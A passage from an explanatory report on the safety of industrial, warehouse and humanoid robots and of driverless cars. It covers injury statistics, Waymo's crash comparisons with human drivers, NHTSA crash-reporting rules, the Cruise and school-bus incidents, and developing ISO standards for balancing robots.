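OSHA's severe injury reports don't include injuries such as a broken finger or a strained back if the worker goes home the same day. They also exclude deaths, which go into other records. The reports cover only employers under federal OSHA, which leaves out most employers in the roughly 20 states with their own workplace safety programmes. One of these states is Michigan, which had six of the 41 deaths Layne counted, tied with Ohio for the most of any state. The reports also omit self-employed people and accidents that employers fail to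 report.

Mobile robots were involved in 30 per cent of these accidents but only 17 per cent of the deaths Layne counted. They may be injuring a growing share of workers as they spread, or their accidents may be less deadly. The two counts cover different years and different injuries, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Twenty years of claims in Ohio

The largest collection of US robot injuries comes from Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*. They searched claims to the state's insurance fund for "robot" and related terms, had three reviewers read each of the 2,399 matches, and kept 1,076.

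Most of these injuries were much milder than those in the OSHA reports. In 85 per cent of claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. The median claim cost $532. The claims cost $8.3 million in total, but almost half of that went to six people who could never work again.

| What happened | Claims | Share of claims | Share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
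| Contact with objects or equipment | 623 | 57.9% | 41.3% | $5,503 |
| Overexertion | 222 | 20.6% | 27.1% | $10,121 |
| Falls, slips and trips | 114 | 10.6% | 29.5% | $21,498 |
| Exposure to harmful substances or surroundings | 93 | 8.6% | 0.9% | $782 |

The other 24 claims were for transport accidents, fires and unknown causes. Overexertion includes back pain from lifting robot parts and strains from loading a machine, so many of these injuries did not involve a robot hitting anyone. Five falls in construction account for about half the cost of all falls, which makes falls look especially expensive.

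Claims fell by 51 per cent between 2001 and 2020, and claims involving more than a week off work fell by 61 per cent. In manufacturing they fell from 68 to 23 a year. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped.

The number of robot injuries may have fallen for reasons that have little to do with robots. Ohio had far fewer factory jobs in 2020 than in 2001, the pandemic closed plants for part of 2020, and the injury rate across US private industry fell by roughly half over the same period. Suresh and colleagues couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for some employers. Still, the falling count is evidence against the idea that robot injuries rise in proportion to the number of robots.

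The fund doesn't cover most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. These may include the car plants with the most robots. The fund's claims include one robot-related death from 2001 to 2020, while Layne counted six in Ohio from 1992 to 2017. The periods differ, but some of the missing deaths were probably at self-insured companies. Some workers also never file claims, because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system.

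Employment agencies, which supply temporary workers, accounted for 114 claims, and in 98 of these the person was working in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues point out that temporary workers often don't know the workplace well and may not get enough safety training.

### What "collaborative" means in the Ohio study

Suresh and colleagues class 75.7 per cent of the claims as collaborative. This figure doesn't show that collaborative arms, which are designed to share a space with people, caused three-quarters of the injuries.

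The reviewers had only one to three sentences describing each claim, which they classed as "collaborative", "autonomous/automatic" or "undetermined". Citing ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, they classed a claim as collaborative if it involved what they considered a collaborative application, such as assembly, material handling, inspection or welding. A worker who cut a hand while loading parts for an ordinary welding robot could therefore count as a collaborative case.

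Many of the 815 collaborative claims probably involved ordinary arms. Manufacturing already had 68 robot-related claims in 2001, years before arms designed for shared spaces became common. In 55 per cent of all claims, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage. To find out whether collaborative arms are more dangerous than fenced ones, researchers would need to know which kind of arm each claim involved and how many hours people work with each kind.

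### Do robots make factories safer overall?

Counts of robot injuries leave out the injuries workers avoided because a robot did the welding or lifting. To look for evidence of these, *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compares injury rates in US regions with different exposure to industrial robots. It uses OSHA records from about 80,000 workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011.

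Gihleb and colleagues link an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers to about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.53 to 1.8. In manufacturing, the reduction was 1.75 per 100. In an earlier version of the paper, they found no effect in sectors less exposed to robots. This supports the idea that robots caused the reduction, because a general improvement in safety would probably have reduced injuries in those sectors too.

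Dividing the 12 injuries prevented per 1,000 workers by the 1.34 robots added gives an implausible nine injuries per robot a year, because robots are concentrated in factories. If a tenth of a region's workers and nearly all its robots are in factories, the factories have gained about 13 robots per 1,000 workers, and the reduction in manufacturing comes to about 1.3 injuries per robot. That is still a large effect, so the true effect may be closer to the lower end of the confidence interval.

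The data have other weaknesses. They cover mainly larger workplaces in dangerous industries, leave out several states and stop in 2011. The robot figures are for regions, so they don't show whether a particular workplace had any robots. A region's average injury rate can also fall because dangerous jobs disappear, even if the remaining jobs are no safer.

Even so, robots seem to prevent much more harm than is recorded in the injury counts. Gihleb and colleagues estimate that the robots added between 2005 and 2011 saved $1.69 billion a year in injury costs. The Ohio claims cost about $0.4 million a year, roughly 1/4,000 as much. Ohio has only a few per cent of US workers, its fund misses many injuries, and the two figures count different costs, but these differences together are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

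Robots may also harm people in ways that don't appear in injury records. In the same US regions, Gihleb and colleagues link the extra robots to a 10.5 per cent rise in deaths from drug and alcohol abuse. They think pressure on jobs may explain the rise. In Germany, they link higher robot exposure to 5 per cent less disability and find no significant effect on mental health.

Evidence from China also points towards fewer injuries. VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025) covers Chinese cities from 2013 to 2019, when the country's robot stock grew almost sixfold. It links one more robot per 1,000 workers to 0.254 fewer serious accidents and 0.035 fewer deaths per 1,000 people. In a separate household survey from 2009 to 2015, people with more exposure to robots were less likely to report an injury at work, and older and less educated workers benefited most.

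The city estimates may be too high. A VoxDev article attributes a 71 per cent decline in deaths to robots, but the death rate fell by only 51 per cent, so the article presumably means 71 per cent of that fall. Even then, better inspections, safer machinery and other changes would account for surprisingly little of the fall. The researchers say that their checks rule out other causes, and the result holds when they exclude cities with a lot of mining. But cities with many car and electronics factories could have improved safety faster for reasons that are hard to measure.

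The international evidence is mixed. Suresh and colleagues cite research finding that injury rates in developing countries rose in the first years after robots arrived and fell later, as safety regulation took effect. A country that is installing robots quickly could therefore have higher injury rates for a few years, even if robots eventually make its factories safer.

### Severe and minor injuries in warehouses

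*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) links warehouse robots to 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more non-severe ones. The data came from more than 140 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Many of Amazon's warehouse robots carry shelves of goods to workers who would otherwise walk the aisles to find items.

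George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) defines an injury as severe if the worker misses work, for example with a broken bone. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains, strains and problems from repeated movements, may put the worker on lighter duties but don't lead to time off.

Warehouse robots take over long walks and heavy lifting, which removes many chances for workers to fall or get badly hurt. But the workers then repeat the same few movements at a faster pace. In online posts, workers at robotic warehouses described the job as less exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items as workers elsewhere.

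A faster pace can increase injuries even if each movement becomes safer. Suppose a worker goes from picking 100 items an hour to 250, and each pick becomes 30 per cent less likely to cause a strain. Strains per hour still rise by 75 per cent, because 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75. A company that measured strains per item would report an improvement even though its workers got hurt more often.

Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase to the pace of work. Minor injuries rose most during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, which supports this explanation.

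With these percentages, total injuries rise unless severe injuries were initially almost twice as common as minor ones. The total isn't a very good measure, though, because it counts a broken hip the same as a sore wrist. Many workers would probably accept a few more sore wrists to avoid a broken hip, but a recurring strain can also end a career.

Comparisons of injury rates at Amazon warehouses with and without robots have produced conflicting results. The news organisation Reveal analysed records from more than 150 warehouses and found injury rates 50 per cent higher at those with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* quotes a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, over 54 per cent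 more than at other sites. But Amazon reports that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and injuries that led to lost time.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differing definitions of "serious". The union coalition includes injuries that put a worker on light duty, which Burtch and colleagues count as non-severe. A site where broken bones became less common and strains more common could therefore look safer by one definition and more dangerous by the other. Amazon also disputed Reveal's definition and said that the time it gives workers to recover had inflated the numbers.

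Amazon's lower lost-time rate fits what Burtch and colleagues found, but its lower overall rate is harder to reconcile with their results. Amazon may have improved the work after 2020, or its robotic sites may differ from the others in age, size or the goods they handle. The union and Reveal figures have the same weakness, because sites with robots may have had different injury rates even without them.

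### Why nobody has a rate per robot-hour

None of the US sources counts both injuries and operating hours for the same group of robots. Layne, Sanders and colleagues, and the Ohio researchers counted injuries but had no record of operating hours. Gihleb and colleagues had employees' working hours, but their injury data don't show which injuries involved a robot.

The injury counts are also poor. The classification system that Layne used, for example, puts surgical robots under the same code as many other medical machines. Schoonover and colleagues add that injury databases don't describe in detail how robot accidents happen. Like Layne, the investigators in Washington State look for cases by searching for keywords.

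Keyword searches are especially likely to miss injuries caused by the pace of work. A warehouse worker with a strained wrist has no reason to mention the robot that brought the shelf. Only four of the robot-related claims in 20 years of Ohio data came from transport, warehousing and utilities combined. Such a count would largely miss the rise in minor injuries that Burtch and colleagues found at Amazon.

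Even a perfectly accurate injury rate per robot-hour could be misleading. Suppose two factories each run 100 arms for 4,000 hours a year, and each has one injury. Both have a rate of one injury per 400,000 robot-hours. The first factory fences its arms, and people go inside for only 20 hours per arm each year, or 2,000 contact hours in total. In the second, someone works within reach of each arm half the time, or 200,000 contact hours in total. Although the two factories have the same rate per robot-hour, an hour within reach of an arm is a hundred times as dangerous in the first.

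The obvious first step would be to add a robot code to the injury records. Layne wrote in 2023 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was looking into one. Separate codes for fixed arms, wheeled robots and humanoids would be much more useful, because a single code could hide a rise in injuries from falling humanoids among the injuries from arms. Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number as well. Investigators would also need to know whether the robot was running automatically, whether there was a barrier, and whether the worker was doing maintenance. Reports on robots with learned controllers should include the software version, since an update can change how the robot behaves.

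The hours should be easier to collect. A robot's control system can record how long the robot runs, and a safety scanner can record how often and for how long somebody is inside the zone it monitors. For warehouse work, employers could add the number of items each worker picks per hour. Employers would have to report these figures even in years without an injury, because the calculated injury rate would be too high if only workplaces with accidents reported their hours.

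## What do crash records show about driverless cars?

Driverless cars have better public safety data than any other embodied system. US companies have to report their crashes to the government, and Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, also publishes its mileage. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. It is less clear whether they also kill fewer people, and no comparable evidence exists for companies that keep their mileage private.

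### What companies have to report

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, ordered named companies to report certain crashes. Before that, the agency's sources of prompt crash reports were limited and inconsistent, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects, not to compare driverless cars with human drivers, which explains many of the difficulties researchers have had with them.

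NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to companies that make or operate automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and to makers of assistance systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand.

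Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days of learning of them. These are crashes in which somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or an airbag deployed. For automated driving systems, they also include crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report other crashes of automated cars by the middle of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Crashes with less damage must also be reported by then if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Late or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

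Earlier versions of NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covered almost any damage, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. They also often required two companies to report the same crash. The 2025 amendment added the $1,000 damage threshold, generally requires only one report per crash, and dropped monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

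The order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive, so crash totals are easy to misread. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 automated-driving incidents with injury or damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and classifies the trend as increasing. But Waymo, which accounts for 68 per cent of the reports, drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024 and about 120 million in 2025. Crashes per mile probably fell, although the higher reporting threshold must explain part of the apparent fall.

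### Waymo's cars and human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
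|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row represents about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Allowing for chance in the count of 183, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 79 to 85 per cent. The last row represents only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58, so its interval is wider, roughly 85 to 99 per cent.

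The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. These are the main types of injury crash:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
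| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and in most of them another vehicle probably drove into the Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers driverless cars from all companies that file reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

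The best independent study gives little sign that Waymo's driverless cars cause rear-end crashes by braking abruptly. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into the back of human drivers' cars, though with only 13 such crashes the difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did.

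Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

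Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes. Waymo's cars also had slightly more crashes with cyclists than expected, but there were only three, which is compatible with anything from 62 per cent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

### Is the comparison fair?

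Critics can object that human averages are an easy standard to beat because they include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that its cars share the road with these drivers, and that nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with either group, but add that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

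Human drivers also have older cars on average, so a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles added a comparison with the latest generation of human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those newer cars and 92 per cent fewer than all cars. So the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

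The mix of roads matters much more. Both Waymo and IIHS leave out motorways, where Waymo still has few miles, so neither comparison applies there. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's figure, which covers a wider urban area without this weighting, is 1.27.

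Part of that difference comes from crashes that people never report. Waymo assumes that the police don't hear about 32 per cent of human injury crashes and raises the benchmark accordingly. The true share may differ from city to city. A rough way to test how much these choices matter is to keep Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 and change only the human rate:

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
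|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 3.77 | 82% |
| Waymo's, without unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| IIHS's, without weighting or unreported crashes | 1.49 | 55% |

The last row understates Waymo's advantage because it counts all of Waymo's known injury crashes but only the human drivers' crashes that were reported to police. Its figures also cover different years. These differences leave the exact size of the reduction open to dispute, but Waymo's rate is clearly lower, at less than half the human rate even in this comparison.

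Waymo's cars also often drive empty between passengers, so there are fewer people to injure. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crash sample had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag and crashes that injured someone both fell by 82 per cent. Empty cars therefore can't explain most of the reduction in injury crashes per mile.

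Another problem is that Waymo's own staff produced much of the research. Waymo replies that journals have peer-reviewed its methods and that anyone can download its mileage and match its crashes to the federal reports. The IIHS study is a better answer to this concern, though it still relies on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. Wrong mileage is unlikely to explain the whole IIHS result, because Waymo would have to have driven less than a third of the miles it reports.

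The companies' descriptions of crashes are harder to trust than the recorded points of contact. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the descriptions and checked the results against the contact points. The contact points showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

Signs of police involvement offer a check on the IIHS judgements. Teoh and colleagues found such signs in 16 per cent of the crashes they had considered too minor to report, 42 per cent of the doubtful ones and 68 per cent of those they had considered clearly reportable. Applying those shares to all of Waymo's driverless crashes in the sample gives about 83 police-reported crashes instead of 64, which would make the reduction about 59 per cent instead of 68.

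### Are there enough miles to compare deaths?

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it doesn't publish a separate figure for them.

According to IIHS data, human drivers in the areas studied were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been involved in roughly six fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles. Waymo had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal.

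With no fatal crashes, the record would be strong evidence of a lower death rate, because a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of doing so well. With two fatal crashes the chance would be about 6 per cent, and with three about 15 per cent, which is too high to rule out luck. The estimate also combines data from years when the software differed and doesn't adjust for where in each city Waymo drives.

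Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but simulating crashes that people caused can't reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

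### Companies that publish less

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in every car. It has to report crashes under the same federal order as Waymo, but in 2025 NHTSA withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential at Tesla's request. Companies can request confidentiality for the description, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Without a description, outsiders often can't tell whether a robotaxi hit someone or someone hit it while it was stopped at a red light.

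The missing mileage is a bigger obstacle. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) reported that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Without mileage, Tesla's crash reports can't show whether its robotaxis are as safe as Waymo's or much more dangerous. Miles driven with an employee on board wouldn't show this either, because the employee may have prevented some crashes.

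Driverless cars are hard to identify in crash records because companies report the type of operator differently. Waymo enters "none" for its driverless cars, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. Jang found that counting only crashes marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 would give 455 for Waymo and one for all other companies combined.

Crash reports can reveal a defect even when they don't include mileage. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a smaller operator, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, some of the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow down for stopped ones. Avride said its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative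 to its mileage. In August it recalled 223 vehicles for a software update. The reporting order seems to work much as NHTSA intended for finding defects.

### Two failures that an average can hide

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

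Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a minor collision, but here it did harm because the software hadn't recognised that a person was under the car. In a table of crash rates, the whole event counts as one injury crash that a human driver started. Cruise stopped driving without safety drivers the month of the crash, and its robotaxi service never recovered. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging.

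Waymo cars have driven past stopped school buses, causing no recorded injuries. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for one, and NHTSA began an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin then reported 19 similar cases since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

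The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times children were getting on and off buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its latest software had fixed the problem. Waymo did announce a recall in December, which for a robotaxi can simply mean a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect as cars stopping for a bus but setting off again too early. Every affected car already had the new software by the time Waymo filed the report.

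On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin again passed a stopped school bus. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No" to a prompt from the car, which then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers made the same mistake. Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March while children were boarding, Talk1370 reports. The safety researcher Philip Koopman concludes that the recall didn't fully solve the problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he expects the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

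None of these cases would have shown up in Waymo's crash rate, because passing a bus without hitting anyone isn't a crash. A fleet could do this hundreds of times before injuring a child. The January case also shows that testing the driving software alone isn't enough when a person in another state can give the software a wrong answer.

### Does waiting cost lives?

In a 2017 RAND report, Kalra and Groves compared allowing driverless cars on the road once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The earlier start saved more lives in most of the scenarios they modelled, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands over several decades.

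A simplified example shows why. Suppose driving kills 1,000 people a year in a region, and driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving. If they were 10 per cent safer than people, they would save 10 lives a year. Waiting ten years for cars that were 90 per cent safer would therefore mean 100 more deaths. After that, the region would save 90 lives a year, but it would save just as many if it had started early, provided its cars had improved as quickly.

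The argument for an early start is weakest on public trust. If a terrible crash in the early years led to a ban that kept the better cars off the road for two years, 180 more people would die, which is more than the early start had saved. Teoh and colleagues say that the Cruise crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. But a long wait might not prevent such a crash if companies need experience on real roads to find their mistakes.

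Others object that robotaxis endanger people who, unlike passengers, didn't choose the risk, such as a child crossing in front of a school bus. A policy could save lives overall and still be unfair if it moved danger from people in cars to people on foot. Waymo's data don't show such a shift. They show 93 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer with cyclists, but they can't rule out that a smaller group, such as children near school buses, is worse off.

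Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, says in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo's estimate gives his point some support, since it implies that human drivers would have had about 841 more injury crashes over the same miles.

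Robotaxis may also add traffic, partly by driving without passengers. But Waymo's injury rate per mile is about 18 per cent of the human rate, so its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced for injury crashes to increase.

These figures are a good case against restricting Waymo in the cities where it already drives. The case is much weaker for a company with no published mileage, because it requires evidence that the company's cars are at least somewhat safer than human drivers. The figures also don't justify leaving a known fault in place, since Waymo could have avoided school buses at certain hours and kept most of the benefit.

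### What humanoid makers could copy

Humanoid makers could copy three of Waymo's practices without having a large fleet. The most useful is publishing miles driven alongside crashes. The equivalent for humanoids would be contact hours, by month and type of place. Waymo also lists which federal crash reports it counted under each outcome, so that others can repeat the calculation. Finally, it publishes its benchmarks before it has enough miles to use them, which makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards.

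A reporting order for humanoids could avoid the mistakes in the one for cars. Teoh and colleagues want mandatory mileage reporting, a single main record for each crash, standard codes for damage, and no descriptions withheld in full. They also want reports to distinguish a remote operator who steers the car from an assistant who only provides guidance. The same distinction would matter for a home robot that an employee sometimes controls remotely. The school bus cases suggest that makers should also count dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as a humanoid walking into a restricted area.

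Police records and traffic surveys provide a crash rate for human drivers, which can be compared with that of driverless cars. Makers of warehouse robots have no such benchmark, because nobody keeps a similar count of how often a person carrying boxes through a warehouse knocks someone over. Employers could record injuries for a year before the robots arrive and compare the same sites afterwards.

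Humanoid makers are also a long way from having enough experience. If Waymo's cars average 15 miles an hour, which is only a guess, they have driven for about 18 million hours on public streets. Digit has worked for 65,000 hours behind barriers, less than half a per cent of that.

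## Which standards and laws apply, and when do they take effect?

Companies can already sell robots that have to balance, but no finished safety standard deals specifically with them. General safety law applies to these robots in the European Union, the United States and China. It mostly sets goals, such as removing hazards where possible, and leaves the numbers and test methods to standards. The main international standard for balancing robots is due in about mid-2028, and it won't cover robots in homes or public places.

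### How ISO writes a standard

BSI, the British standards body, published a summary of the proposal for ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots. The proposal explained why existing standards weren't enough. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot that travels. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites. A two-legged robot in a warehouse therefore had no standard of its own, although the proposal says companies were already using such machines.

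An ISO standard normally goes through six stages:

| Stage | What happens | ISO 25785-1, as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National standards bodies vote on whether to start | Accepted by mid-2025 |
| Preparation | A working group of specialists writes a working draft | Done |
| Committee | National bodies on the committee comment on a committee draft | Under way |
| Enquiry | All of ISO's national members can comment and vote, over 12 weeks | To come |
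| Approval | They vote yes or no on the final text, over two months | To come |
| Publication | ISO publishes the standard | Planned for about mid-2028 |

The current stage comes from ISO's project page for *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The planned date is based on *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a technology company in the working group. Novanta says that development began in July 2025 and should take three years. A committee draft after about one year suggests that the project is roughly on schedule.

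*Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*, an article on the trade site Robot Today, gives an earlier forecast, with publication in 2026 or 2027. The enquiry and approval stages were still to come as of June, so 2026 was unlikely, and 2027 would mean finishing at least six months early. ISO can skip the approval vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes, but expecting none seems optimistic for the first standard on a new kind of machine.

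Manufacturers, safety engineers and other specialists write the draft at multi-day meetings, and smaller groups revise it between meetings. According to Robot Today, experts from Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and the American robotics association A3 lead the group. These companies know more than almost anyone about how balancing robots fail, but they also benefit from requirements that their own robots can already meet. National bodies later vote on the draft, which provides some protection against this, though they often rely on experts from the same industry.

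### What the standard for balancing robots leaves out

ISO 25785-1 will apply to robots that need active control to keep their balance, whether they have legs or wheels. It will cover them only in industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access. Shops, museums and private homes don't qualify.

Manufacturing and warehousing accounted for only 18 per cent of humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. The standard might also cover laboratories and centres that record training data, because the definition depends on who can enter, not what the robot does. But it clearly won't cover a robot that dances at a shopping centre or greets visitors.

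It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. The humanoid that kicked a girl at the Xiangyang museum would have been outside its scope because the public was present, and probably also because staff were steering it. Other exclusions include freezers, explosive atmospheres, and loads such as acids and molten metal. A company using a humanoid in a cold store would have to assess the extra hazards without guidance from the standard.

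Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a Part 2 on integration, meaning how to install the robot for a particular job. For example, Part 1 might specify how a maker must measure a loaded robot's stopping time, and Part 2 might specify how much space to leave around the robot in an aisle. Until Part 2 exists, employers and installers will have to work out much of the integration themselves.

The two parts won't cover every robot that looks like a person. A humanoid torso on a stable four-wheeled base doesn't need active balance, so it would probably come under ISO 26058-1, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*. That standard was still a working draft, according to its latest project page.

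### Standards for arms, homes and walking

These are the main standards and guidance documents that a robot maker might use:

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robot arms and their installation | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other mobile robots in such workplaces | Working draft |
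| ISO 13482 | Personal care and other service robots | Revision nearing final approval in May 2026 |
| ISO 18646-5 | Walking performance of legged service robots | Published in July 2026 |
| ANSI/A3 TR R15.108 | US guidance on balancing industrial robots | In preparation in 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on AI and functional safety | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements for AI in safety functions | In preparation in 2026 |

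Robot arms have the most detailed standard, ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011, and the part on installation grew from 72 pages to 223. The new edition also includes guidance on separation distances and contact forces that was previously in a separate document. In October 2025 the United States adopted it as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which Robot Today describes as the first US robot standard to treat cyberattacks as a safety risk. This addition is useful because an intruder who changes a speed limit can make a well-designed arm dangerous.

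Agility Robotics, which helps write both TR R15.108 and ISO 25785-1, described them as still in preparation in 2026. Robot Today presents TR R15.108, the US report, as guidance that makers can already use until ISO 25785-1 is ready, but Agility is the better source. Companies won't have to follow the US report even when it is finished.

The closest standard for home robots is ISO 13482, from 2014. Its revision covers how to identify hazards and assess risks in different situations. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that this isn't enough, because people and robots change each other's behavior. For example, an older person may step backwards when a robot approaches, and the robot may then choose a new path that makes them step back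 again. The person could fall even if each movement was within the robot's limits.

Lee says that the standard recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour but has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise between a person and a robot. This criticism is fair because two makers could both follow the standard and reach very different conclusions about how close a robot may come to someone with a walking frame. The standard does include the wheelchair-style stability tests mentioned earlier. Lee's complaint that it lacks enforcement is weaker, because a standards committee can't fine anyone and enforcement has to come from law.

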